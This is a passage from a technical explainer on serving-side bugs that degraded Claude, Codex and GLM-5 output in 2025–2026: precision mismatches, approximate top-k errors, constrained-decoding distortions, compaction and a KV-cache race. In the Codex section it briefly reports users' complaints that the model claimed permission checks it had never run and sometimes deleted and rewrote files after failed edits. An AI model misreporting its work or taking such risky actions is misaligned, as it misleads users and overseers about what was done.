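| Париж | −2 | 0.2% | 3 | 23.7% |
| the | 2 | 11.4% | 2 | 8.7% |
| located | 1 | 4.2% | 1 | 3.2% |

The Russian word is now the second most likely candidate, and any top-p setting above about 0.64 keeps it. The sampler can apply its cut-off correctly and still output the wrong word, because the cut-off removes only tokens that were assigned low probabilities. Anthropic normally sets top-p to 0.99 or 0.999, which would keep all four candidates here.

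Before the postmortem, Anthropic had announced a fault with the same dates on its status page. The notice, quoted in Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, dates the trouble with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. Anthropic warned of "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code" and blamed an update to its inference software, which it had since reversed. This bug could be expected to disrupt tool calls, because they have to follow a strict format. One wrong token, such as a stray Thai word that a reader could skip over in prose, can make a call unusable to the harness.

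The notice is almost certainly about the corruption bug, although its dates don't exactly match those in the postmortem. Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that the problem ended on 28 August for both Opus models. But according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic was still removing the update from Opus 4 on the afternoon of 29 August. Sonnet 4 kept the faulty configuration until 2 September, five days after Anthropic repaired Opus 4.1. Anthropic did not mention Sonnet 4 in the August notice, so its engineers may not yet have known that the same fault affected that model.

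### Two precisions, two answers

The history of the top-k bug begins in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes failed to produce the most likely token at temperature 0. Such a fault is easiest to recognise at this setting because greedy decoding should always choose the most likely token. The engineers added a workaround and left it in place.

The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. Claude computes the probabilities of the next token in 16-bit bf16, but a TPU's vector processor works natively in 32-bit fp32. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, can therefore speed up a program by running some operations in fp32 even where the programmer asked for bf16. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default in Google's source code for XLA.

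More precision sounds harmless, but trouble can arise when only some of the operations get it. The gap between 1 and the next bf16 number is 1/2⁷, according to PyTorch's tutorial on precision. It doubles at each power of two, so between 16 and 32 it is

16 × 1/128 = 0.125

Near 20, then, bf16 can represent 19.875, 20.000 and 20.125 and nothing in between. Suppose token A has a logit of 20.05 and token B has 20.00. The value 20.05 is 0.05 away from 20.000 and 0.075 away from 20.125, so it rounds down:

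| Token | Exact logit | Stored in bf16 | Stored in fp32 (to two decimals) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20.05 | 20.00 | 20.05 |
| B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

In bf16 the two tokens tie, and in fp32, where the gap between neighbouring numbers in this range is about 0.000002, A wins. A tie does little harm by itself, since A is only about 5% more likely than B. But sampling takes several operations, and they have to agree with each other. Here is one way in which they could fail to, again with invented numbers:

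1. An operation looks for the highest logit. The compiler has moved it to fp32, so it returns 20.05.
2. The next operation discards every token whose logit is below the highest. It compares the bf16 values, and A's is 20.00.
3. Because 20.00 is less than 20.05, the operation discards A, the very token it should have kept.

This fits Anthropic's description. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely ran at different precisions and identified different ones, and sometimes the most likely token was missing from the list of candidates.

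A change that the engineers merged on 11 August 2025 included a few lines of code that reproduced the fault from December. Those lines showed that the compiler was working as designed, since the setting exists to allow this kind of substitution. The mistake was in Anthropic's code, which relied on a consistency that the compiler had never guaranteed. Kellogg described the problem as chips returning results in different precisions and exposing a bug in JAX, a Python library often used to write code for XLA. By Anthropic's account, the mismatch was between operations and was not a compiler bug.

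### The bug behind the workaround

Once the cause seemed clear, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code. The new version, deployed on 26 August, removed the mismatch and improved the handling of tokens close to the top-p cut-off. The engineers also removed the December workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. Without anyone knowing, the workaround had been hiding a different and more serious fault in approximate top-k, this time in the compiler. It probably hid this fault by restoring the missing top token, which it did regardless of what had removed it.

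Approximate top-k is a faster way to find the most likely tokens. Finding them exactly means sorting a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Claude's models are so large that Anthropic spreads each one over dozens of chips, so the sort has to combine data from all of them. AI chips are also bad at sorting because they are designed to multiply matrices. In *Faster Approx. Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) timed the selection of the top 2% of values in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B during training. On one type of TPU, exact selection took 27 times as long as the multiplication that produced the values, and approximate selection took nine times as long.

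The method has two stages. It first deals the list into buckets and keeps only the largest value in each. Then it sorts the survivors and returns the top K. Take eight tokens with the logits 9, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 0 and 4, and deal them into four buckets in turn:

| Bucket | Values | Survivor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 and 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 and 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 |

The three highest survivors are 9, 7 and 4, while the true top three are 9, 8 and 7. The method lost the 8 because the 8 shared a bucket with the 9. When it works correctly, the method makes only this kind of error, so it never loses the highest value, which is always the largest in its bucket.

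With more buckets, such collisions become rare. The user chooses a target for recall, r, the average share of the true top K that the method finds, and the number of buckets has to be about

B ≈ (K − 1) / (1 − r)

The default target in JAX is 0.95. For the top 40 tokens, the formula then gives 39 / 0.05 = 780 buckets, so the second stage sorts 780 numbers instead of perhaps 100,000. The second most likely token disappears only if it shares a bucket with the first, a chance of about 1 in 780, or 0.13%. The 40th disappears about 5% of the time because it can share a bucket with any of the 39 tokens above it. Anthropic accepted the approximation because the errors fall mostly on tokens that the sampler would rarely pick, and losing one of them hardly changes the text.

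The compiled version on the TPUs broke these rules. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Anthropic sent Google's engineers a short program that reproduced the error on a TPU but gave the right answer when compiled for a CPU, which is good evidence that the method itself was not flawed.

### The cost of a missing word

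The damage from a missing top token depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose the model is completing "She poured the tea into the", and the sampler loses the most likely word before the draw. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.38, so rescaling divides each of them by 0.38:

| Word | Correct probability | After losing "cup" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 0.62 | 0 |
| pot | 0.25 | 0.66 |
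| mug | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| sink | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Every remaining word becomes 2.6 times as likely as before. Usually the model writes "pot" or "mug", and the reader doesn't notice that anything went wrong. About one time in twelve it writes "sink", which is strange but still English.

The result is worse where the model is almost certain. In a line of code that needs a closing bracket, the bracket might have a probability of 0.999, with the remaining 0.001 spread over tokens that would all break the program. If the sampler drops the bracket, it has to choose one of those tokens, and each becomes a thousand times as likely. The same fault can therefore produce a slightly odd word in an essay and a syntax error in a program. Models also often have only one good candidate for the next token in names, numbers and quotations.

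Anthropic did not describe this bug's symptoms separately or publish the share of requests it affected. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the system as choosing lower-quality responses more often than it should, which seems a fair description of the usual case. A user who found a syntax error in Claude's code in the last week of August could not have known whether it came from the corruption bug, approximate top-k or an ordinary mistake by the model.

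Of the three bugs, only the corruption bug is known to have produced visibly degenerate text, which consisted of isolated foreign characters and broken code. Misrouting made answers worse but left them readable, and approximate top-k probably did the same most of the time. Anthropic reported no endless loops or emotional breakdowns like those in the Gemini output that users had posted that summer, so serious sampler faults in a widely used model evidently don't have to cause either.

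### Why it took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell the first reports from the usual complaints. Willison remarked at the time that claims of a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic's tests had shown nothing unusual. Before a release, the company runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers check some answers by hand and try each change on a small group of users. In the postmortem, Anthropic conceded that these evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

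A rough calculation shows how noise can hide a bug like the misrouting. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions on a benchmark right. The bug affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of those answers, so the score falls by 0.4 percentage points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, chance moves the score by about 1.8 points in either direction. To detect the drop with reasonable confidence, engineers would need about 80,000 questions both before and after the change. Even that would not help if the tests ran on a separate copy of the system, because the questions would bypass the faulty router.

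Anthropic explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which also helped hide the faults. Claude can return to English after a stray Thai word and still reach the right answer. A benchmark that marks only the final answer will count that response as correct, though a person reading the whole response would notice the Thai word immediately. Tests of final answers therefore reveal less about faults in the serving stack when a model is better at correcting its own errors.

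Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company defended the rules but acknowledged that they kept engineers from examining the faulty conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports that did arrive looked like random deterioration with no single cause. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the change that sent more short requests to the long-context servers. Anthropic did not immediately connect the two, because such changes are routine and it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. The complaints alone could not have shown which layer was at fault, because users made very similar ones in early 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude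 Code quality reports*, the inference layer was working correctly.

The approximate top-k bug was especially hard to pin down. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, partly because the batch size changed. Thinking Machines notes, in a passage Willison quotes, that this affects TPUs as well as GPUs. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

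Compilation can explain that last behaviour. A compiler like XLA often fuses neighbouring operations into a single kernel to save time. Samaga and colleagues mention, for example, that it can combine the first stage of approximate top-k with the matrix multiplication before it. If an engineer adds an instruction to record an intermediate value, the compiler may fuse the operations differently, and the new machine code may not contain the error. The error then returns when the engineer switches the recording off. Anthropic did not publish the exact cause, but a bug in compiled code can easily behave like this.

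### The repairs

On 2 September, Anthropic dealt with the corruption bug by restoring the previous configuration. It fixed the routing error on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September. It reversed the approximate top-k change on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. On 12 September it did the same for Opus 3, after noticing that users' reports matched the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite long efforts, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

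The engineers also found that exact top-k no longer slowed the system down as much as it once had. They switched to it permanently, moved some other operations to fp32, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Meanwhile, they worked with Google's XLA team to fix the compiler. The new code may slightly change which tokens near the top-p cut-off are included, so Anthropic said a few customers might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

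To catch similar faults earlier, Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably tell a working installation from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. This might have revealed the misrouting. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. That check suits the corruption bug but would miss a fault that replaces one ordinary word with another, such as "cup" with "pot". Anthropic also announced better tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening its privacy rules, and asked people to keep reporting bad answers.

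Mike Hearn, a software developer whom InfoQ quotes, found this list of remedies incomplete and was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that compare a piece of code's output with a known correct result. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output for a person to read, and the company's plans relied mainly on more evaluations of the whole model. The criticism has force, because approximate top-k must always return the highest value in the list, and that is easy to check. Running this check on real TPUs with many batch sizes might have caught the error before any user saw it. But the bug also depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of top-k alone could have missed it.

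Roune, who led the software for one generation of Google's TPUs, puts more of the responsibility on the compiler. *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* calls approximate top-k a new operation in XLA that evidently had not been tested enough, though Samaga and colleagues date the algorithm to 2022. Roune considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine learning compiler, which makes the case more worrying for everyone else. He regards intermittent correctness errors as the worst software bugs. A system that is occasionally wrong can pass its tests and go on giving bad answers for a long time, whereas a crash gets attention at once.

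InfoQ reports that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth slower development and a worse experience for customers. The postmortem partly supports his doubt, since the corruption and top-k bugs occurred only on TPUs. The routing bug supports it less, because a company with only one kind of chip could also send requests to the wrong group of servers.

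### What users still wanted to know

Anthropic disclosed the problems in stages. It announced the Opus fault on 29 August, reported two further bugs on 9 September, one of which had begun five weeks earlier, and published a full explanation on 17 September. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised on LinkedIn and said the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

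The notice of 9 September angered some customers. In the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a user complained that people were paying $200 a month while the company kept silent, and demanded change logs, the percentages of misrouted requests and exact times for each update. The user also objected that Anthropic considered Opus 4.1 unaffected, and described the model losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. But Anthropic had admitted a fault in Opus 4.1 on 29 August, and said in the September notice that it was still monitoring reports about that model. The user's experience can't be linked to any particular bug, since a model may also lose track of a long document when the server is working properly.

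Eight days later, the postmortem provided some of what the blogger had asked for, including the dates and the routing percentages. Kellogg still called it "the minimum level of transparency" and thought customers deserved more. The largest gap is that Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the routing bug, so nobody outside the company can say how many answers contained foreign characters or lost their most likely word.

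Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save money. The company denied this in its postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Nothing in the technical account contradicts the denial, but the suspicion had some basis. The corruption bug came from a speed optimisation, and Anthropic had adopted approximate top-k because it was faster. That operation failed only at certain batch sizes, so the quality of some answers may have varied with server load, although Anthropic never intended it to.

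## Codex, October 2025: a sampling bug that switched languages

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user quoted lines from the model's work plans, including "Focus. No more mistakes" and "This is the last warning". Another user's Codex kept reporting permission checks it had never performed. The cause of both is unknown.

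On 31 October, six weeks after Anthropic's postmortem, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported the results of an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team. The team had found several small faults, along with changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. One of the small faults made the model switch languages partway through an answer.

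### How OpenAI searched

OpenAI's main product metrics and its employees' use of Codex had shown no immediate sign of trouble, so the team needed better information from users. OpenAI rebuilt the feedback command in version 0.50 of the Codex program so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Anthropic, by contrast, had struggled to match complaints to changes in its systems.

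The team also simplified the system. It moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers used. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a service on or off, and was removing 80 more. Sixty switches allow about a billion billion combinations, far too many to test.

To look for patterns across all users, the team trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention, roughly whether people keep using the product. The inputs included the language model, the version of Codex, the operating system, the time of day, the group of servers, the hardware and the customer's plan. If users leave more often after one type of chip has served them, and the other inputs don't explain it, that chip is worth investigating. Such a correlation can't prove a fault, so the team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware.

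Codex sends its requests through OpenAI's Responses API, which turns them into tokens for the model and the model's tokens back into a response. In another check, the team reviewed more than 100 changes to this software and compared the raw tokens it sent to the engine across versions spanning several months. This is a strong test of everything that happens before a request reaches the engine, because if the model receives the same tokens as before, a change in how the software assembled them can't explain its behavior.

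Meanwhile, a small group spent a working week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time. The investigation produced these results:

| What the team examined | Result | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of hardware | Slightly worse performance on some older machines | Removed them |
| Constrained sampling | A bug that could switch languages, in under 0.25% of sessions | Fix due within days |
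| Compaction | Worse results the more often it occurred in a session | New method and a warning to users |
| File edits | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again | Limits on risky sequences of edits |
| Slow tasks | The model retried them with longer and longer time limits | Training of future models |
| Codex versions from 0.40 onwards | No decline; version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens | None |
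| Tokens sent to the engine | Two extra newline characters around the list of tools, with no effect on performance | None |
| Web search, and two months of prompt changes | Neither caused a decline | None |
| Errors in setting the working directory | No change in frequency | None |
| Response times | No clear slowdown, but an avoidable delay of up to 50 milliseconds on some requests | Fix in progress |

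OpenAI did not identify the older hardware or say how much worse it performed. The retention models gave only "some support" to the finding, so removing the machines was partly a precaution.

### How constrained decoding works

Tibo describes the constrained sampling (also called constrained decoding) in Codex as a way to get "something similar to structured outputs", a feature OpenAI introduced for developers in 2024. A program that reads a model's output usually needs an exact format, such as JSON, which arranges data as named fields inside brackets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), training alone brought one version of GPT-4o to 93% on a test of complicated formats, and constrained sampling brought it to 100%.

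The developer supplies a schema, which describes the fields and the type of value each may contain. OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar. As in vLLM, the engine masks every forbidden token, giving it a probability of zero, and updates the mask after sampling each token. For example, an opening bracket may start the output, but it may not come next when the model is halfway through a field's name.

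If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the probability that the model gave token t, the probability after rescaling is

p′(t) = p(t) / Z for every t in A, and 0 for every other token

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in A. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) uses the same formula and points out that a mask can guarantee the format without leaving the content untouched, because the field names become part of the text from which the model predicts the values.

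When Z is close to 1, the model already wanted to write something permitted, and the mask changes almost nothing. When Z is small, the mask overrules the model. Here is an invented case in which Z is 0.002:

| Candidate | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| All other forbidden tokens | 0.098 | No | 0 |
| 제거 (Korean for "removal") | 0.0015 | Yes | 75% |
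| All other permitted tokens | 0.0005 | Yes | 25% |

The Korean word's probability rises from about 1 in 700 to 3 in 4, because dividing by 0.002 multiplies the probability of every permitted candidate by 500. At temperature 0, the sampler would choose it every time. If the engine applies the mask before top-p, top-p won't remove the Korean word, because it is already the most likely candidate. The engine also wouldn't report an error, because the output satisfies the grammar.

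### An English answer that ended in Korean

In OpenAI's example, a user asked about a function in a program, and GPT-5-Codex explained in several English sentences that only some code for creating demonstration data used it. It then switched to Korean for the last sentence, advising the user that, after removing the function, they should have that code call a different command directly.

The Korean sentence is grammatical and follows sensibly from the English ones, unlike the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers a few weeks earlier. The model was evidently still processing the conversation correctly and producing sound logits. One wrong token would be enough to explain the whole sentence, because once the text contains a Korean word, more Korean is the natural continuation.

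OpenAI did not publish the exact fault. Tibo wrote only that a subtle bug "led the token sequence to become out-of-distribution for the model", meaning unlike the sequences it had seen in training. The team later confirmed that the bug could account for the reported language switches. A mask that wrongly excluded sensible tokens would have this effect, as in the table above. This could happen if, for instance, the engine kept applying a tool call's rules after the call had ended.

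A second possibility fits OpenAI's wording at least as well. A tokenizer can represent the same text in several ways, so "function" might be one token or "func" followed by "tion". Training uses almost only the standard version, but a grammar that checks characters may accept either. If the constraint pushed the model into unusual splits, the text would look normal on the screen, but the token sequence would be of a kind that was very rare in training. The model's predictions would then become less reliable, and the language could change at a later token for which Z was close to 1.

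The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, or one in 400, so an ordinary benchmark would probably miss it, just as Anthropic's tests had missed its three bugs. But 100,000 sessions could include up to 250 affected ones, enough for users to post screenshots regularly. The bug was also far too rare to explain a general decline in quality, and OpenAI did not present it as the explanation.

### Loops that satisfy the grammar

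Constrained decoding can also produce loops. OpenAI offers an older option, JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, and JSON permits any amount of blank space between its elements. *Structured Outputs*, a page in OpenAI's documentation, warns that if developers turn this mode on without asking for JSON in the prompt, the model may produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. The small-Z arithmetic explains why. Most of the model's probability is on prose, which the mask forbids, and blank space is the most likely option left. To prevent this, the service returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the input.

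A model can get stuck in the same way while writing JSON. rlouf (2024), in *Provide more restrictive defaults for white space patterns in JSON*, called repeated new lines a common problem for users of Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding. The correction that followed gives the example of a line that needs 12 spaces of indentation. The grammar permits extra spaces, and the model often gives a high probability to a 13th, then a 14th, and so on without end.

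Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment that Willison quotes, described failures in JSON mode and Structured Outputs as "rarer but more catastrophic" than ordinary formatting errors. A model that makes an error can keep generating valid output without closing the object, and the customer pays for all of it. Without the mask that enforces the format, it would probably have broken the format early, and the developer could have retried at once.

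*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) attributes such loops to a distortion that occurs even when the mask works as designed. If you let the model write freely many times and kept only the outputs that fit the format, you would have a fair sample of what the model would write in that format. Masking one token at a time gives a different distribution of outputs, because the mask checks only whether a token is permitted now, not where it leads. To match the fair sample, the engine would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would finish with a valid output.

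Suppose a model has just written the last value in an object. It gives a space a probability of 0.6 and the closing bracket 0.4, and both are permitted. After a space it would go on to finish correctly only 1% of the time, and after the bracket 90% of the time. The fair weights are

space: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006

bracket: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

so the space should come up in 1.6% of outputs. With the mask it comes up in 60%, although Z is 1 and the mask has removed nothing at this step. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a working constraint can keep an output alive on a path that would otherwise have ended in an error. The engine can't easily calculate the second factor, which depends on everything the model might write next. The paper reports that these loops are more common in smaller models. It regards a penalty on recent repetition as a makeshift that leaves the distortion in place.

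Repetition penalties can also make JSON invalid, because JSON legitimately repeats its field names. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tested a penalty called DRY on a Qwen model and a Llama model, using 24 prompts for structured output. DRY penalises tokens that would continue a sequence already in the text, but certain characters, called "breakers", interrupt the matching. Removing all the breakers eliminated the detected loops but reduced the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% for Qwen and from 27% to 11% for Llama.

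Models can also loop in JSON without a mask. *LoopGuard* (2026) includes 300 prompts, averaging 3,853 tokens, designed to make models loop while they extract names from long, repetitive transcripts. The prompts only describe the required format, and the typical failure is a duplicated field or fragment. An investigator who finds a loop in structured output therefore has to repeat the request with the constraint off before attributing the loop to the constraint.

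User reports about recent models seldom include such a test. In *Structured output returned 138 k blank/newline characters in JSON response*, a developer describes GPT-5.1 returning part of the requested data under an enforced schema, followed by about 138,000 blank characters. Another user blamed the prompt, which asked for a bare list and then for a written report after the JSON, neither of which the schema allowed. This explanation is plausible, because such a conflict would make Z small just where the data ended, but nobody in the thread tested it.

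The evidence is weaker for Google's Gemini 3. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Gemini 3 Flash often printed "end.end.end" until it ran out of tokens. The user blamed an enforced JSON schema, saying the model could not finish because it could not find a token that satisfied the schema. The loops stopped when the user described the format in the prompt instead, but the user also added guidance on how to reason, so either change could have helped. The loops also occurred in the model's thinking, where a schema that applied only to the final answer could not have forced any tokens. Others in the thread had seen loops in Google's coding tool, Antigravity, for which Google's staff suggested a different explanation, that the agent had met an unexpected error and was trying too hard to fix it.

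### Summaries of summaries

Compaction probably affected more Codex users than the language bug did. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the history and starts again with the summary as the first message. The user can keep working, but the model no longer has anything that the summary left out. It might retry an approach that the user ruled out an hour ago.

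The second compaction in a session summarises text that already contains a summary, so losses accumulate. If each round kept 90% of the details that matter, about 59% would remain after five rounds. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as a session went through more compactions. The team changed the method to avoid these nested summaries and began warning users that long conversations make the model less accurate. The early November release notes for version 0.54.0 list both the warning and a new compactor.

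Compaction discards history on purpose to make room, whereas Claude Code's harness lost history in 2026 through a programming error. Compaction can still make a product seem to deteriorate, and Tibo reports that a growing share of sessions used it. Suppose that Codex completes 80% of tasks in ordinary sessions and 70% in compacted ones. If the compacted share rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate drops from 79% to 77%, though neither the model nor the software has changed.

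### The fault that the investigation missed

On 30 September 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, its engineers merged a security measure that slowed some users' work by a factor of ten or more. The programs that Codex starts to run the model's commands, such as Python, inherit settings called environment variables, some of which list the folders to search for shared software libraries. The measure deleted those library settings before the main part of Codex started. This made no difference on many machines, but on others a program could no longer find its fast mathematics library and silently used a slow one, or did its calculations on the main processor instead of the GPU.

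In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes tracing the fault and reporting it to OpenAI on 8 January 2026. A matrix multiplication test took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11.3. OpenAI merged a fix by the next day. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed the cause, mentioned "10x+ performance regressions" and thanked Fitch for the investigation. Fitch also reports a slowdown of 100 to 300 times for GPU work but gives no timings for it, and OpenAI's notes don't include that figure.

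It is not entirely clear when the fault first reached users. Fitch dates it to version 0.43.0, on 1 October, while OpenAI's release notes list the change under version 0.44.0. Both versions came after the complaints of mid-September, so this fault can't have caused the earliest complaints. In a longer version of the account, Fitch writes that OpenAI's specialists investigated for weeks and "walked away without a root cause". This overstates the failure, since Tibo says they found several causes in about a week of work.

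The fault was hard to find because the deletion happened before Codex began keeping logs and produced no warning. The code in OpenAI's fix shows that the measure ran only in public releases, not in the debugging versions that engineers use to look for faults. OpenAI explained in the fix that it had added the measure as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem. It had originally made the measure optional, for users who switched on a "secure mode".

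The October investigation included a test that might have caught the problem. The team compared every Codex version from 0.40 to the latest, including releases from before and after the change. They found no decline, probably because the test machines could find their libraries without the deleted settings. The retention models were also unlikely to catch the problem, because their inputs included the operating system and the Codex version but not how users had installed their libraries.

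The team also found that the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which Tibo attributed to GPT-5-Codex's persistence. The retries may have been a symptom of the slowdown, since a calculation that suddenly takes eleven times as long will also run into time limits. To a user, the retries would look like poor judgement by the model. Nobody has published evidence connecting them to the slowdown.

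OpenAI's main conclusion still held after the discovery, because a fault confined to certain machines doesn't explain a general decline. But the October version comparison could rule out a fault in the Codex program only on machines set up like the ones in the test. Fitch found the difference by printing the library setting in an ordinary terminal and then from inside Codex, where it was empty.

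## GLM-5, 2026: garbled and repeated text under heavy load

Users of coding agents that ran on GLM-5 models were getting garbled text, repetition and obscure Chinese characters. In spring 2026 the models' developer, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), traced these problems to two timing errors in the handling of the KV cache, where the engine stores its results for earlier tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI had found serving bugs in 2025 that put foreign words into answers, but neither company tied endless repetition to those bugs.

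GLM-5 is an open-weight model that uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token. Z.ai described its investigation in a post titled "Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving". TraeAI's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates the Chinese version to 30 April. In an e-mail to developers, Z.ai also acknowledged "occasional garbled outputs and unexpected behavior", especially under heavy workloads, and said it had reproduced them. A Reddit user posted the e-mail, and hallucinated's *GLM-5* reprints part of it.

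### Weeks without a reproduction

Z.ai handles hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a detailed English summary of the post. In a search that took weeks, its engineers first tried and failed to reproduce the faults on a local installation. They then simulated production traffic, varied the ratio between two groups of servers and raised the load. Under those conditions, 3 to 5 requests in every 10,000 went wrong.

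Z.ai took its failure to reproduce the faults locally as a sign that the model itself was not the main cause. That evidence is weak if the local test was small. At 4 faults per 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 33% chance of showing at least one, and a 95% chance requires about 7,500 requests. The link between the faults and load is much better evidence, because the model's weights don't change with load.

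### Separate servers for prefill and decode

Z.ai runs prefill, which needs a lot of computation, on one group of servers and decode, which mostly needs memory, on another. According to SGLang's documentation, when one engine does both, each new prompt interrupts the answers already in progress. Coding agents send very long prompts, which cause long interruptions. Many large services therefore separate the two phases and send the KV cache across the network.

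NVIDIA's *SGLang Disaggregated Serving* describes the handover for SGLang, an open-source inference engine:

1. The request arrives at a decode server, which contacts a prefill server and reserves pages of its own GPU memory for the cache.
2. The prefill server processes the prompt and writes the cache straight into those pages.
3. The decode server keeps checking whether the transfer has finished, and then starts generating the answer.

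The write uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine place data in another machine's memory with little involvement from the processors. This makes the write fast, but it also means that no program on the decode server checks whether the page still belongs to the same request when the data arrives.

### The late write

Z.ai's main fault arose when a request ended early, for instance because the user cancelled it. The decode server then took back the memory before the prefill server had finished with it. The sequence below is a reconstruction, with an invented page number:

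| Step | Decode server | Prefill side | Contents of page 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reserves page 7 for request A | Starts on A's prompt | Nothing useful yet |
| 2 | Learns that the user has cancelled A and frees page 7 | Continues with A | Nothing useful yet |
| 3 | Gives page 7 to request B | Writes B's cache | B's data |
| 4 | Starts B's answer | A's write arrives | A's data |
| 5 | Reads page 7 to generate B's next token | | A's data |

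Request B now has a piece of someone else's conversation in the middle of its own. Every number in the page is valid, so nothing crashes and the engine reports no error. The answer may still be right if B's prompt is long and the page held an unimportant part of it, but if the page held the function that the agent is editing, the model has lost the text most important to the task.

Load matters because several things have to go wrong together. Suppose that on a busy service users or time-outs cancel 1% of requests, that in 20% of those cases a write is still on its way, and that the server has reassigned the page before the write arrives in 20% of those. The rate of corruption is

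0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

On a quiet test machine, the same three numbers might be 0.1%, 2% and 1%, because requests rarely time out, transfers finish quickly and freed pages stay unused. Multiplied together, they give 2 in 10 million. The numbers are invented, but they show how a fault can be 2,000 times rarer on an engineer's machine than in production, with identical software. A local test that never cancels a request would not reproduce it.

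With Z.ai's fix, the decode server notifies the prefill server when a request ends early, and does not reuse the memory page until the prefill server replies that it is safe. The prefill server sends that reply only if it has not begun writing or has finished all its writes. In the table, step 3 can then happen only after A's write has finished, so B's data overwrites A's rather than the reverse.

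This ties up some memory, since pages sit idle while the servers exchange messages. It also leaves open what to do if the prefill server crashes and never replies. According to its documentation on cancelled transfers, SGLang uses a timeout in a similar place, keeping records of failures and cancellations until it expires. If a decode server stopped waiting and reused the page too soon, the fault would return.

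The direction of the transfer also matters. According to llm-d, an open-source project for running engines on clusters, the prefill server pushes the cache to the decode server in SGLang, whereas the decode server pulls it in vLLM. A decode server that pulls the cache starts the transfer itself, so it can more easily detect that the transfer is still under way. But with pulling, the prefill server could reuse the memory that holds its copy before the decode server has finished reading it.

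### How much the fix helped

The published anomaly rates don't match. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* gives a rate of over 0.001% before the fix and below 0.0003% after it. The stress test's rate of 3 to 5 in 10,000 is 0.03% to 0.05%, at least 30 times the lower bound before the fix. The stress test may have been much harsher than ordinary traffic. Or someone may have added a percent sign by mistake, since 0.001 and 0.0003 without it are 10 and 3 in 10,000, which is close to the stress test's rate.

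On either reading, the rate fell by at least 70%. Because the engineers changed one thing, the drop is good evidence that the late write caused most of the anomalies, and better evidence than the failed local tests. Some anomalies remained, which suggests at least one other cause.

### When the leaked text is readable

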